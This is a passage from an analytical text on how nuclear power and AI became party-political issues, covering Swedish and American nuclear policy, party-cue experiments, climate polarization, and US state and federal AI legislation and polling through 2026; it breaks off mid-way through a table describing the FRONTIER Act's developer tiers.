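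The referendum was advisory, but the parties had promised to respect it. Every option on the ballot included a phase-out, and parliament decided that the last reactor should close by 2010. In the meantime the utilities finished the six reactors that were under construction or awaiting fuel, which doubled the number in operation.

The date was thirty years away and parliament set no timetable for individual plants, so no government had to do much about it. Under the phase-out policy, Sweden closed one reactor at Barsebäck, across the water from Copenhagen, in 1999 and the other in 2005. In 2009 a center-right coalition that included the Centre Party agreed to let companies replace old reactors, and parliament approved the change the next year by 174 votes to 172. Between 2015 and 2020 the owners shut four more reactors, mostly because low electricity prices and a special tax made them unprofitable.

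Sweden's six remaining reactors produce about 30 percent of its electricity, and the government now wants more. In 2023 it changed the national target from fully renewable to fully fossil-free electricity, which allows nuclear power. The government press release *Nästa stora steg för ny kärnkraft i Sverige* (Regeringskansliet, June 2026) announced that the state would become part-owner of a company planning reactors at Ringhals on the west coast.

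The Centre Party has now joined a government that intends to build nuclear reactors. It had promised during the 2026 election campaign to support the Social Democrats, but switched sides on November 29. *New Swedish government to maintain nuclear focus* (Cunnane, 2026) reports that the four coalition partners agreed to continue the planned expansion of nuclear power. Fifty years after Fälldin's victory, his party accepted the reactors and got other things it wanted from the coalition.

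Supporters of nuclear power know that a later coalition could reverse this policy too. Regeringskansliet's *Utredning föreslår ny ersättning för kärnkraft som avvecklas* (2026) describes an official inquiry's proposal to compensate companies if political decisions force their reactors to close. A future parliament could still close the reactors, but it would have to pay for doing so.

### The United States after Three Mile Island

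The American parties never put nuclear power to a national referendum, as the Swedish parties did, and Congress never set a date for closing reactors, but construction largely stopped anyway. Utilities ordered no new reactors for about three decades after 1978, and they cancelled every one they had ordered after 1974. Demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected, while interest rates and construction costs were rising. The industry's decline began before the Three Mile Island accident, but the accident made it worse.

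President Jimmy Carter, a Democrat who had worked on naval reactors as a young officer, appointed a commission to investigate. The commission blamed poor training and complacency as much as faulty equipment. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over regulation from the Atomic Energy Commission, then tightened its rules on operators, control rooms and emergency planning. These rules were binding and addressed the human error that had turned a minor fault into a partial meltdown. Plants still ran well under the new rules. American reactors produced less than 60 percent of their potential output in 1980 and about 90 percent by the early 2000s.

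The emergency rules also gave local politicians a near veto. On Long Island, a utility spent more than $5 billion on a reactor at Shoreham. In 1983 Suffolk County, which had a Republican executive, concluded that residents could not evacuate safely, and Mario Cuomo, New York's Democratic governor, also refused to take part in emergency planning. The plant never went into commercial operation. Opponents in a two-party system could still stop individual reactors.

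The Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 has lasted without working. Passed with support from both parties, it required the Department of Energy to search for two permanent burial sites, with the understanding that one would probably be in the West and one in the East. The department had to begin taking waste from the utilities by January 31, 1998, and the utilities' customers would pay for disposal through a small charge on nuclear electricity. A state could reject a site, but Congress could overrule the state.

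Few states wanted to store nuclear waste. In 1986 the Department of Energy dropped its search for a site in the East, and a year later Congress told it to study only Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The other two finalists were in Texas and Washington, the home states of the Speaker of the House and the House majority leader. Nevadans called the law the "Screw Nevada bill". The two parties had largely agreed on it, at the expense of a small state with little influence in Congress at the time.

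After Harry Reid, a Nevada Democrat, became Senate majority leader, the Obama administration stopped work on the Yucca Mountain nuclear waste site in his state in 2010. Congress has not funded the site since, but it has not repealed the law that names it either. Yucca Mountain therefore remains the only legal destination for the country's spent fuel, though there is no plan to use it. The waste stays at the power plants, and taxpayers have paid utilities more than $10 billion in damages because the government missed its 1998 deadline to start collecting it. Germany and Sweden have not opened a permanent store for spent fuel either, though Sweden has chosen a site and begun building.

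### Building again, with votes from both parties

Republican voters have long liked nuclear power more than Democratic voters have. In a 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center, 69 percent of Republicans and 52 percent of Democrats wanted more nuclear plants. Overall support rose from 43 percent in 2020 to 59 percent in 2025. Democratic politicians also became more supportive, mainly because reactors emit almost no carbon dioxide. The party's 2020 platform was the first since 1972 to endorse nuclear energy.

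The result was the ADVANCE Act of 2024. The House passed it by 393 votes to 13. The Senate passed it by 88 to 2, with only Bernie Sanders and Ed Markey opposed, and President Joe Biden signed it in July. Its supporters had attached it to a bill on grants for fire departments, and few voters heard about it, which fits the "Secret Congress" argument.

The Act lowered fees for companies seeking advanced reactor licenses and set deadlines for reviewing some applications. It also required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation does not "unnecessarily limit" the use of nuclear energy. Markey objected that this would put the industry's interests ahead of safety. The wording recalls the Atomic Energy Commission's former role as both promoter and regulator of nuclear power, but the Act did not change the legal standard for safety. Faster reviews are not necessarily worse, and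 the German experience suggests that keeping reactors out of use also harms people.

President Trump went much further without Congress. On May 23, 2025, he signed Executive Order 14300, which told the NRC to revise its regulations and decide on new reactors within eighteen months. The order also directs the agency to refocus on encouraging new nuclear power, according to Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*. In June he dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic member of the commission. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes a 553-page licensing proposal, reported that July. A broader proposal followed in September and would apply to existing plants as well as new ones (Hale, 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*).

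The first major reactor rule under the order became final in October 2026. It lets companies support their applications with test results from reactors that the Energy Department or the military has authorized. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) reports that applicants must still meet all the NRC's requirements and explain how their design and site differ from the ones tested. The rule seems a sensible way to avoid repeating work, provided the NRC checks the differences carefully.

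Under another rule change, in November, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards will concentrate on "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies and other important safety questions, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The committee is a panel of outside experts that Clinton Anderson made permanent in 1957. Its chairman supports the change. But someone has to decide in advance which designs raise important questions, and in the 1960s the most serious problem, with the emergency cooling system, was in designs that utilities were ordering by the dozen.

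Because these are agency rules, they are easier to reverse than the ADVANCE Act. The new Democratic majorities could vote to overturn recent ones in 2027 under the Congressional Review Act, but Trump could veto the resolution. A later president could order the NRC to start rewriting them. Democrats who voted for faster licensing in 2024 may not want to undo the rules.

### What a small party could get

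The German Greens won 6.7 percent of the vote in 1998 and obtained a national deadline for ending nuclear power, which produced about a quarter of the country's electricity. No American group with that much support could have done the same. A party that won 6.7 percent of the vote in every congressional district would win no seats, and opponents of nuclear power who voted for a major party had to accept its position on everything else. Opponents therefore turned to courts, state governments and county evacuation plans, which could delay or stop a particular plant but not set national policy.

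Coalitions also forced parties to take public positions on nuclear power. German voters knew which parties wanted to close the reactors and which wanted to keep them, and could vote accordingly. In the United States, reactor construction slowed through thousands of decisions by utilities, regulators and judges, and few voters could have said who was responsible.

But getting a policy through a coalition did not make it last. Conservatives undid much of Germany's first phase-out after eight years, and the second survived because they had voted for it. Sweden's parties all accepted a phase-out in 1980, but the date was distant enough to suit those who did not really want one. Spain may be the next country to reverse its phase-out. A left-wing government planned to close its reactors, which supplied about a fifth of the country's electricity. Heatmap's *Europe’s Tilt Back Toward Nuclear Is Almost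 Complete* (2026) reported that conservative parties that favor nuclear power won the election in late November 2026. Spain's reactors are still running, so the new government can keep them open far more easily than Merz could rebuild Germany's.

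## How a new technology becomes a party issue

Most people lack the time or training to study a new technology, so they base their initial opinion of it on the positions of politicians they trust. Psychologists have measured the effect of these party cues by changing only the party label on a proposal.

### What a party label does to an opinion

Geoffrey Cohen published the best-known experiments of this kind in 2003 as *Party over Policy*. He asked liberal and conservative students to judge a welfare program. Some read about a generous one that paid a family with one child about $800 a month and helped with housing, day care and college. Others read about a harsh one that paid about $250 a month and ended sooner. Without party labels, liberals preferred the generous program and conservatives preferred the harsh one.

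Cohen told other students that one party in Congress overwhelmingly supported the program and the other overwhelmingly opposed it. Liberals in this group supported the harsh program if they thought Democrats did, and conservatives supported the generous one if they thought Republicans did. A difference of more than $500 a month between the programs no longer detectably influenced their views. The students denied that the parties' positions had affected them, though they expected other people to be affected, especially their opponents. Knowing those positions also changed what they assumed the program would do, which may be why they felt they were judging it on its merits.

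In *Psychological Barriers to Bipartisan Public Support for Climate Policy* (2018), Leaf Van Boven, Phillip Ehret and David Sherman applied the idea to climate policy. Some people in a national panel read about cap-and-trade, in which companies buy and sell a limited number of permits to pollute. Others read about a carbon tax that returned the money to the public. For each policy, the researchers told some readers that it came from Democrats and others that it came from Republicans. Supporters of each party liked either policy better when it came from their own side. This held even though Democrats had become the main champions of cap-and-trade and the carbon tax followed conservative principles.

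The same researchers' surveys in 2014 and 2016 found that most Republicans believed in climate change, though less firmly than Democrats did, so disbelief can't fully explain why Republicans opposed climate policy. People in the study also overestimated how closely other voters followed their party. A legislator who makes the same mistake may give up on a bill that voters would have accepted.

These experiments gave people a clear cue about policies they knew little about, which is when cues should work best. In 2011 the political scientist John Bullock gave people more detail about a health care proposal and found that the details influenced them at least as much as the cues did. In a 2023 study, Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand tested 4,531 Americans on 24 issues. They told some people where Donald Trump or Joe Biden stood, and gave some people arguments for the other side. The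 leader's position often moved people more than the arguments did, but the arguments worked about as well on people who knew that their leader disagreed as on people who didn't. Voters seem to add a cue to whatever else they know, which may not be much when a technology is new.

### Climate change before and after the split

Party cues can divide voters only if the parties' leaders visibly disagree, and the leaders once largely agreed on climate change. George H. W. Bush, the Republican candidate for president in 1988, promised to fight the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect". In 1992 he signed the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change, and the Senate consented to it without a roll-call vote. When Gallup asked in 1997 whether the effects of global warming had already begun, 52 percent of Democrats and 48 percent of Republicans said yes. By 2008 about three quarters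 of Democrats thought so, but only about four in ten Republicans did.

Politicians took longer to divide completely over climate policy. In 2003, a cap-and-trade bill from John McCain, a Republican, and Joseph Lieberman, a Democrat, failed in the Senate 43 to 55, with six Republicans in favor. Both presidential nominees supported cap-and-trade in 2008. But only eight House Republicans voted for a cap-and-trade bill in 2009, and the Senate never voted on it. Bob Inglis, a Republican from South Carolina who had proposed a carbon tax, lost his primary in 2010.

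Many Republican voters may have turned against climate policy because Al Gore and other Democrats supported it. In *Party Cues in the News*, Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula compared decades of climate coverage with opinion polls. They found that Democratic politicians' messages were more common in the news than those of Republican sceptics, and that Republican opinion seemed to respond more to the Democratic messages. These findings cast doubt on the usual explanation, which is that Republican politicians, helped by fossil fuel companies and friendly think tanks, taught Republican voters to doubt the science.

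Merkley and Stecula's result suggests that a party can polarize an issue by championing it. But the order of events in news coverage and polls does not prove causation. Republicans might have dismissed Gore less readily if their own leaders had kept agreeing with him, and companies could influence those leaders through donations and primaries without appearing in the news.

Voters may also doubt a problem because they dislike the proposed solution. In an experiment Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay published in 2014, Republicans read a scientific statement about future warming alongside a possible solution. The statement was accepted by 22 percent when the solution was government regulation and by 55 percent when it was free-market technology. The study was fairly small, but a 33-point difference is hard to reconcile with the idea that people simply weigh the science and then choose a policy.

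Many countries made climate policy without such a split. Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 set legally binding limits on emissions, and only a handful of MPs voted against it. The Conservatives kept the law when they took office in 2010 and tightened its target in 2019. Sweden has taxed carbon since 1991 under governments of the left and the right. Australia is closer to the American pattern. A Labor government introduced a carbon price in 2012, and its conservative successor repealed it in 2014. Cross-party agreement can also end. In October 2025 the British Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the 2008 Act.

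The American split did not stop all climate action either. Arnold Schwarzenegger, a Republican, signed California's main climate law in 2006, and under Republican governors Texas became the country's largest producer of wind power. In September 2022 the Senate voted 69 to 27, with 21 Republicans in favor, to join an international agreement to cut hydrofluorocarbons, which Congress had already limited at home.

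The largest American climate law, the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, passed without any Republican votes. Democrats used budget reconciliation, so the law mostly subsidized clean energy and put few limits on polluters. In July 2025 Republicans used the same procedure to end many of the subsidies early. Reconciliation let a united party pass a climate law alone, but it made the law weaker as regulation and much easier to undo.

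### AI before it had party lines

In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff studied AI while most American politicians were still forming their views on it. In December 2021 they emailed a survey to 7,355 state legislators. They also examined the hearings, speeches and votes behind AI laws that three states passed between 2019 and 2022.

The survey found a good deal of agreement between the parties. About 65 percent of the legislators wanted to start regulating AI right away, with no significant difference by party. When asked whether AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern or would not be too difficult to address, 76 percent of Democrats and 70 percent of Republicans called them a major concern. But the parties disagreed about how to regulate AI. Formal government regulation had the support of 67 percent of Democrats and 38 percent of Republicans, while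 most Republicans preferred less formal oversight. They also disagreed about police use of AI, with 51 percent of Democrats and 18 percent of Republicans saying the risks outweighed the benefits.

Only 129 legislative offices replied, about 2 percent of those contacted, though they came from 44 states. Republicans made up 65 percent of the sample but only 54 percent of all state legislators, and people who answer a survey about AI are probably more interested in it than their colleagues. With about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans in the sample, a gap between the parties must reach roughly 18 points before it is unlikely to be due to chance, so apparent agreement on any of these questions could hide a moderate disagreement. The divisions over policing and formal regulation are too wide to dismiss.

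The laws themselves are better evidence, because legislators had to vote on them.

| Law | Main requirement | How the parties voted |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Public access to the workings of tools that assess defendants before trial | Unanimous support |
| Illinois, 2019 | Notice and consent before AI analyzes a job applicant's video interview | Support from both parties |
| Illinois, 2021 | Reports on applicants' race and ethnicity from employers that let AI alone decide whom to interview in person | A small group of Republicans opposed |
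| Colorado, 2021 | Insurers' own tests for discrimination, with reports on the results | Party-line vote |
| Colorado, 2022 | A pause on new facial recognition in police forces and public schools, with interim rules | Republicans divided |

Jacobson and colleagues identify four possible triggers of a partisan fight, including how sponsors define the problem. Supporters of the Idaho bill first argued that the tools could be racially biased, and the bill required proof that they were not. Opponents replied that the bias was speculative or did not exist. The Republican sponsor, Representative Chaney, then argued that whatever people thought about bias, defendants and the public should be able to see inside the "black box". He dropped the proof requirement, and the bill passed unanimously. But in Illinois and in Colorado's insurance debate, racial discrimination became the main subject, and votes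 divided more by party.

The choice of policy tool also affects whether a technology becomes a party issue. The 2019 Illinois bill only required employers to tell applicants about the AI and get their consent, and it left its House committee without debate or witnesses. Two years later, some Republicans rejected a reporting requirement as a burden on small businesses, even though it included no enforcement. Representative Wheeler, a fellow Republican, had described it as "dipping our toe in the water".

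Legislators also take cues from the people who testify. Ten insurance associations opposed Colorado's insurance bill or sought sweeping exemptions from it, while twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. No academics testified, and every Republican ended up siding with the industry. The next year, six academics supported the facial recognition bill and only two witnesses opposed it, one of them from Clearview AI, which sells the technology. The state's association of police chiefs favored a pause. The survey also found that legislators of both parties were about equally willing to consult academics on AI's ethical and social effects.

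Industry sometimes favored regulation. The American Bail Coalition, which represents companies that insure bail bonds, helped draft the Idaho bill. Courts use risk assessment tools to release defendants without bail, so the tools threatened its members' business. Republicans who listened to business had a reason to vote for the bill.

The last trigger is the policy area, or subsystem, to which an issue belongs. Each subsystem has its own experts, lobbyists and old quarrels. AI could belong to several, so a sponsor could attach the issue to whichever offered the best chance of success, a practice Jacobson and colleagues call "subsystem shopping". Chaney presented the Idaho bill as a question about government's use of technology instead of another fight over criminal justice. Some doubters took an interest after the ACLU, a civil liberties group, described a lawsuit over the state's use of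 algorithms in Medicaid, the public health insurance program. Colorado's facial recognition bill covered schools as well as the police, which made it harder to treat as a vote for or against law enforcement.

Subsystem shopping differs from the change of venue that Baumgartner and Jones described in nuclear power, because Chaney stayed in the same legislature and changed what the complaint was about.

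Much of the agreement in these cases depended on weaker governance. Idaho's law gave the public access, with no exception for trade secrets, but it no longer required anyone to show that the tools were fair. Representative Flowers, an Illinois Democrat, warned that notifying applicants might do nothing about discrimination while helping employers justify their use of AI. Jacobson and colleagues call this kind of agreement a "pseudo-consensus", because Democrats may see a mild law as a first step while Republicans may see it as a way to avoid a tougher one. Colorado's facial recognition law is the encouraging exception, since it imposed one of the toughest restrictions of the group and still won some Republican votes.

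The study looked only at laws that passed. State legislators introduced nearly 150 AI bills in those years, but only five regulatory ones became law. The researchers could examine four of these (they count the two Illinois laws as one case). Partisan conflict may have killed some of the other bills, which this method would not detect. So few cases also can't show which trigger matters most. The two Colorado bills had different subjects, witnesses and tools, and one regulated private companies while the other mostly regulated public bodies. Academics may also be more willing to testify when a bill is not already a party fight. The four triggers are plausible things to watch for, but the study did not establish that they cause partisan conflict.

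### Thirty-three parliaments

In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) looked for party divisions over AI and work in countries with very different party systems. They collected 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026 and used a language model to find the 5,317 that connected AI with jobs, wages, skills or working conditions. The model, which was not told the speaker's party, also classified whether each speaker described AI as a threat or an opportunity and what the speaker wanted done. In 97.8 percent of cases, it agreed with a human coder about whether a speech was relevant.

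Parties raised AI about equally often but described it very differently. Among speeches with a clear diagnosis, about nine in ten from the radical left presented AI as a threat to workers, and Green parties also tended to present it this way. Conservative, liberal, Christian democratic and radical-right parties spoke of opportunity in 80 to 86 percent of such speeches. Social democrats mentioned threat and opportunity about equally. Radical-right politicians sounded much like mainstream conservatives, even though workers whose jobs are vulnerable to automation are more likely than others to support the radical right.

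Of the responses that speakers proposed, 55.2 percent involved support for adoption and investment, 21.8 percent involved regulation and restriction, and most of the rest involved training. A voter who wants AI kept out of some workplaces has few parties to turn to beyond the radical left and some Greens, which is the lack of choice that Schattschneider worried about.

Chueri and Törnberg also found that governing parties were more likely to describe AI as an opportunity and to favor adoption, while opposition parties put more stress on threats and regulation. This difference remained after they accounted for country, year and type of party, though it was smaller than the ideological differences. Governments are responsible for economic growth and usually have an AI strategy to defend, whereas opposition parties can point to the risks without having to govern. A party's concern about AI may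 therefore fade somewhat when it wins power, but these models cannot establish this because they do not follow the same parties into and out of office.

The results cover only AI and work, so they provide no direct evidence of how parties treat weapons or systems that escape human control. Even within AI and work, the label "regulation" can be misleading. The largest topic under it, at 36.1 percent, was copyright and the protection of creative industries and the media, well ahead of rules on how employers use algorithms to manage people.

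### American opinion in late 2026

By September 2026, warnings from inside AI companies had made the technology's dangers front-page news, and most polling on technology was about them. The results look contradictory because the polls measure opinion on three different questions: whether the government should require safety, how serious the danger is, and whether the United States should slow AI development if China does not.

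Support for AI safety rules was too high to leave much room for a party split. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86 percent of adults wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9 percent did not. Even if only three in ten of the adults surveyed were Republicans, and everyone who did not support the standards was among them, more than half of Republicans would still have supported the standards. In another September survey, *Trump and AI* (2026), 80 percent of Democratic and 73 percent of Republican likely voters put safety ahead of innovation.

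These polls show support for a principle, but respondents did not have to weigh a particular bill and its drawbacks. The state legislators of 2021 also agreed on AI's risks but disagreed about formal regulation. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* gave likely voters a plainer choice between government regulation and leaving AI to the free market, and they favored regulation by 64 percent to 26. That majority is large, but smaller than in the other polls.

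The parties were much further apart on how serious the danger is. In a poll for The Economist from September 18 to 21, 53 percent of Democrats called AI's risks very serious, compared with 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans (YouGov, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026). The gap was similar in an AP-NORC poll, where 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026).

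These gaps of 22 to 24 points are approaching the 2008 gap over global warming, though the questions are too different for a strict comparison. They also seem fairly new. Jacobson and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe in which Democrats supported developing AI more than Republicans did. If the parties' supporters have switched positions since then, lasting differences in how liberals and conservatives see technology cannot alone explain the divide over AI.

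Competition with China divides people further over AI. In a Politico poll, 63 percent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents were split on whether to slow down if that might mean falling behind (Goddard, 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*). Trump's voters were particularly likely to consider keeping the lead important. In the AP-NORC poll, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to call competition with countries such as China highly important (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast, a new AP-NORC poll*). It is consistent for a Republican to want safety standards and think the risk is real but still oppose a slowdown that China does not join.

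Many Republicans did not yet know Trump's position on AI. He publicly opposed slowing it down, but *Trump and AI* found that only 42 percent of Republicans thought he gave priority to innovation, while 28 percent thought he put safety first and the rest were unsure. Although 77 percent of Republicans approved of his performance as president, only 40 percent approved of his handling of AI, and 42 percent had no opinion. If Cohen's results on party cues are a guide, Republican support for safety rules could fall as more of these voters learn where Trump stands. Tappin and his colleagues' results suggest that support need not collapse if voters also keep hearing reasons for the rules.

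### Who owns the issue

Polls have produced conflicting results on which party voters trust more with AI. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a New York Times/Siena poll in which Republicans led slightly on AI, the only issue on which they were ahead. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) put Democrats 13 points ahead. Rasmussen also found a significant Democratic advantage.

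| Poll, September 2026 | Democrats | Republicans | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times/Siena, in Rothschild | 40% | 42% | – |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, registered voters | 42% | 29% | 13% no difference, 16% no opinion |
| AP-NORC, in Labow, all adults | 23% | 21% | 39% neither, most of the rest both equally |

The wording of the polls probably matters more than any change in opinion during the month. AP-NORC polled in the days before Quinnipiac published its results and still found the parties almost level. AP-NORC let people say that they trusted neither party, and more chose that than chose either party. Quinnipiac recorded "no difference" only when people volunteered it, so some who trusted neither may have named the party they generally preferred. Quinnipiac's sample also favored a Democratic House by 12 points, almost exactly the Democrats' lead on AI.

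On these figures, voters did not clearly trust either party more on AI. Only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans trusted their own party more, Ortutay and Sanders reported, and roughly three in ten in each party trusted neither. Most voters in a Reuters/Ipsos poll thought that both the Trump administration and Congress were taking the risks too lightly, according to Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026). Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, said of Washington, "You're all just sitting there." She told the AP that Democrats might talk more about AI but probably wouldn't handle it better.

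## AI in American party politics, 2023 to 2026

By the time Stewart complained, Congress had been discussing AI for three years, and for much of that time the parties got along well. In the autumn of 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine closed "Insight Forums" with his fellow Democrat Martin Heinrich and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman came to the first, along with union and civil rights leaders. In May 2024 the four senators published a "roadmap" in which they called for at least $32 billion a year for AI research outside defense but left regulation to the Senate's committees. House leaders set up a task force of twelve Republicans and twelve Democrats under two Californians, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Ted Lieu. In its report of December 2024, the task force made 89 recommendations and favored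 moving step by step through existing agencies.

None of this placed any duty on the companies building the most powerful systems, which the industry calls frontier models. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, proposed licenses for such models in September 2023, but the Senate never voted on the idea. That October, President Biden issued an executive order that required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked it in January 2025, on his first day back in office.

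Congress did act on a harm with identifiable victims. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including fakes made with AI, and gave websites 48 hours to remove an image after a complaint. The House passed it 409 to 2. In January 2026 the Senate passed a bill that would let victims sue, according to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026). The 2025 law is binding and well targeted, but it does not address the dangers that worried people about frontier models.

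### Ninety-nine to one

The first big fight in Congress was over whether to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on most state AI laws into their main budget bill, which passed the House by a single vote. Republicans were using reconciliation, so Democrats could not filibuster the bill. In the Senate, Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, rewrote the moratorium to fit the reconciliation rules. Under his version, states that regulated AI would risk losing some federal broadband money.

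Seventeen Republican governors objected to the moratorium. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, wanted to protect her state's law against imitating musicians' voices. She and Cruz agreed on a weaker five-year version, but she abandoned the deal a day later. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote against removing it.

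The senators agreed less than the margin suggests. Cruz himself voted to remove the provision once it was certain to lose. The vote settled only that Congress would not block the states, which is much easier to agree on than what the rules should be. Still, the Republicans could not keep their own members united on one of the industry's main requests, even though they controlled the White House and both chambers and needed no Democratic votes.

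Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, described an openly split Republican Party. Trump and his technology adviser, David Sacks, wanted a single, light set of rules. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a representative from Georgia, insisted that states "must retain the right to regulate". Conservatives who worried about children, religion and jobs gave many of the same reasons as Democrats.

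Republican leaders tried again that autumn to block state AI laws through the annual defense bill, which often carries unrelated measures because Congress passes one every year. They gave up in December. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, said that "both sides are kind of dug in", according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. Negotiators also dropped a measure on AI chips that had support from both parties and had already passed the Senate. It would have made Nvidia and other chipmakers offer their advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China, and Nvidia and the White House opposed it.

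Trump then acted without Congress. His order of December 11, 2025, told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, told the Commerce Department to list the laws it found objectionable, and threatened to withhold some broadband grants. A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, since that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. The Illinois legislature still passed a frontier safety bill the following spring.

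### Why a Democratic governor said no

California is the best example of what happens when polarization cannot block legislation, because in 2024 Democrats held the governorship and more than two thirds of both legislative chambers, and the state has no filibuster. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, proposed SB 1047, a bill that applied to models costing more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down completely, and hire outside auditors. The attorney general could have sued them if a model caused a disaster or threatened to.

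The bill passed both chambers comfortably. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, as did Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker, and eight other California Democrats in Congress. Elon Musk, by then campaigning for Trump, supported it. Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. His main stated objection was that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones that might be just as dangerous.

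That objection is serious, but it can't be the whole explanation, because exactly a year later Newsom signed another bill by Wiener, SB 53, that also applies only to very large models. Its main duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. SB 53 left out the audits and the shutdown requirement. Companies must publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents within fifteen days, and not punish whistleblowers. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is small for companies of that size.

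Something similar happened in New York. The state's RAISE Act, sponsored by the Democratic assemblyman Alex Bores, originally forbade companies to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul, also a Democrat, signed it in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to bring it close to California's law and cut the top fine to $3 million. Illinois later passed its own law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) explains that all three laws rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

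In *Toward a Federal Framework*, the Washington research group CSIS compared state bills through June 2026 and found that the strictest had failed, while modest ones that mirrored what companies already did had become law. Gridlock between the parties cannot explain this in states that one party controls. Better explanations are the attentive industry that Schattschneider described and governors' worries about driving away employers. These modest laws still turn promises that companies could have quietly dropped into legal duties, though how much that achieves depends on enforcement. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that the choices California makes in carrying out SB 53 will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

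### The draft that divided the Democrats

On June 4, 2026, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democratic representative from Massachusetts, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. They argued that AI policy "can only be built to last if it's written by both parties" (quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Two more representatives from each party joined them.

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the main requirements of the 269-page draft. Companies with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish a framework explaining how they assessed catastrophic risk, protected their models from theft and handled dangers from models they used internally. The draft defined a catastrophe as more than fifty people killed or injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Fines could reach $1 million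 a day.

In exchange, states could not enforce laws that specifically regulated the development of AI models for three years, though they could still enforce laws on how people used AI. Trahan's office said the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized" (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The Great American AI Act*, 2026). In practice, federal rules would replace them.

Lieu, who had worked with Obernolte on the 2024 task force, helped lead the opposition. He co-led a House Democratic commission on AI, which said the same day that the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment". The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, and the ACLU also objected to the preemption. So did Americans for Responsible Innovation, a safety group led by the former Democratic representative Brad Carson, which had begun advertising in Massachusetts against Trahan's plan before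 she published it.

Their objection makes more sense given the reach of existing state laws. The big developers all do business in California, so they have to obey its law wherever their models run. A federal law that merely copied it would add little safety and would stop states from going further. Carson called this turning a floor into a ceiling. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, thought the draft was the best federal framework anyone had proposed but would do more harm than good unless its sponsors narrowed the preemption.

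Supporters of preemption can reasonably argue, as *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026) does, that fifty sets of state rules would cost companies a great deal and might contradict one another. The federal government can also do things that a state cannot do well, such as test models with classified information about weapons. Whether preemption is justified depends on how much federal protection the states would get in exchange for their power. The draft offered rather little, because its framework requirement resembled what California had already enacted, although it did add outside audits.

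Republicans weren't united behind the draft either. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, favored preemption but said he would look to the Energy and Commerce Committee for AI legislation rather than to Obernolte, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that some industry groups also opposed the draft.

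### What the FRONTIER Act would do

Obernolte and Trahan spent seven weeks revising the frontier part of the draft and introduced it on July 23 as the FRONTIER Act, with three sponsors from each party (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). A new under secretary in the Commerce Department would oversee the companies. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes three tiers of developer. Developers in the higher tiers must also meet the duties of the tiers below.

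| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations | Publish a report on each new model's abilities and risks; report serious incidents |
| Large | Over three years, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; register with the government; pass a yearly outside audit |
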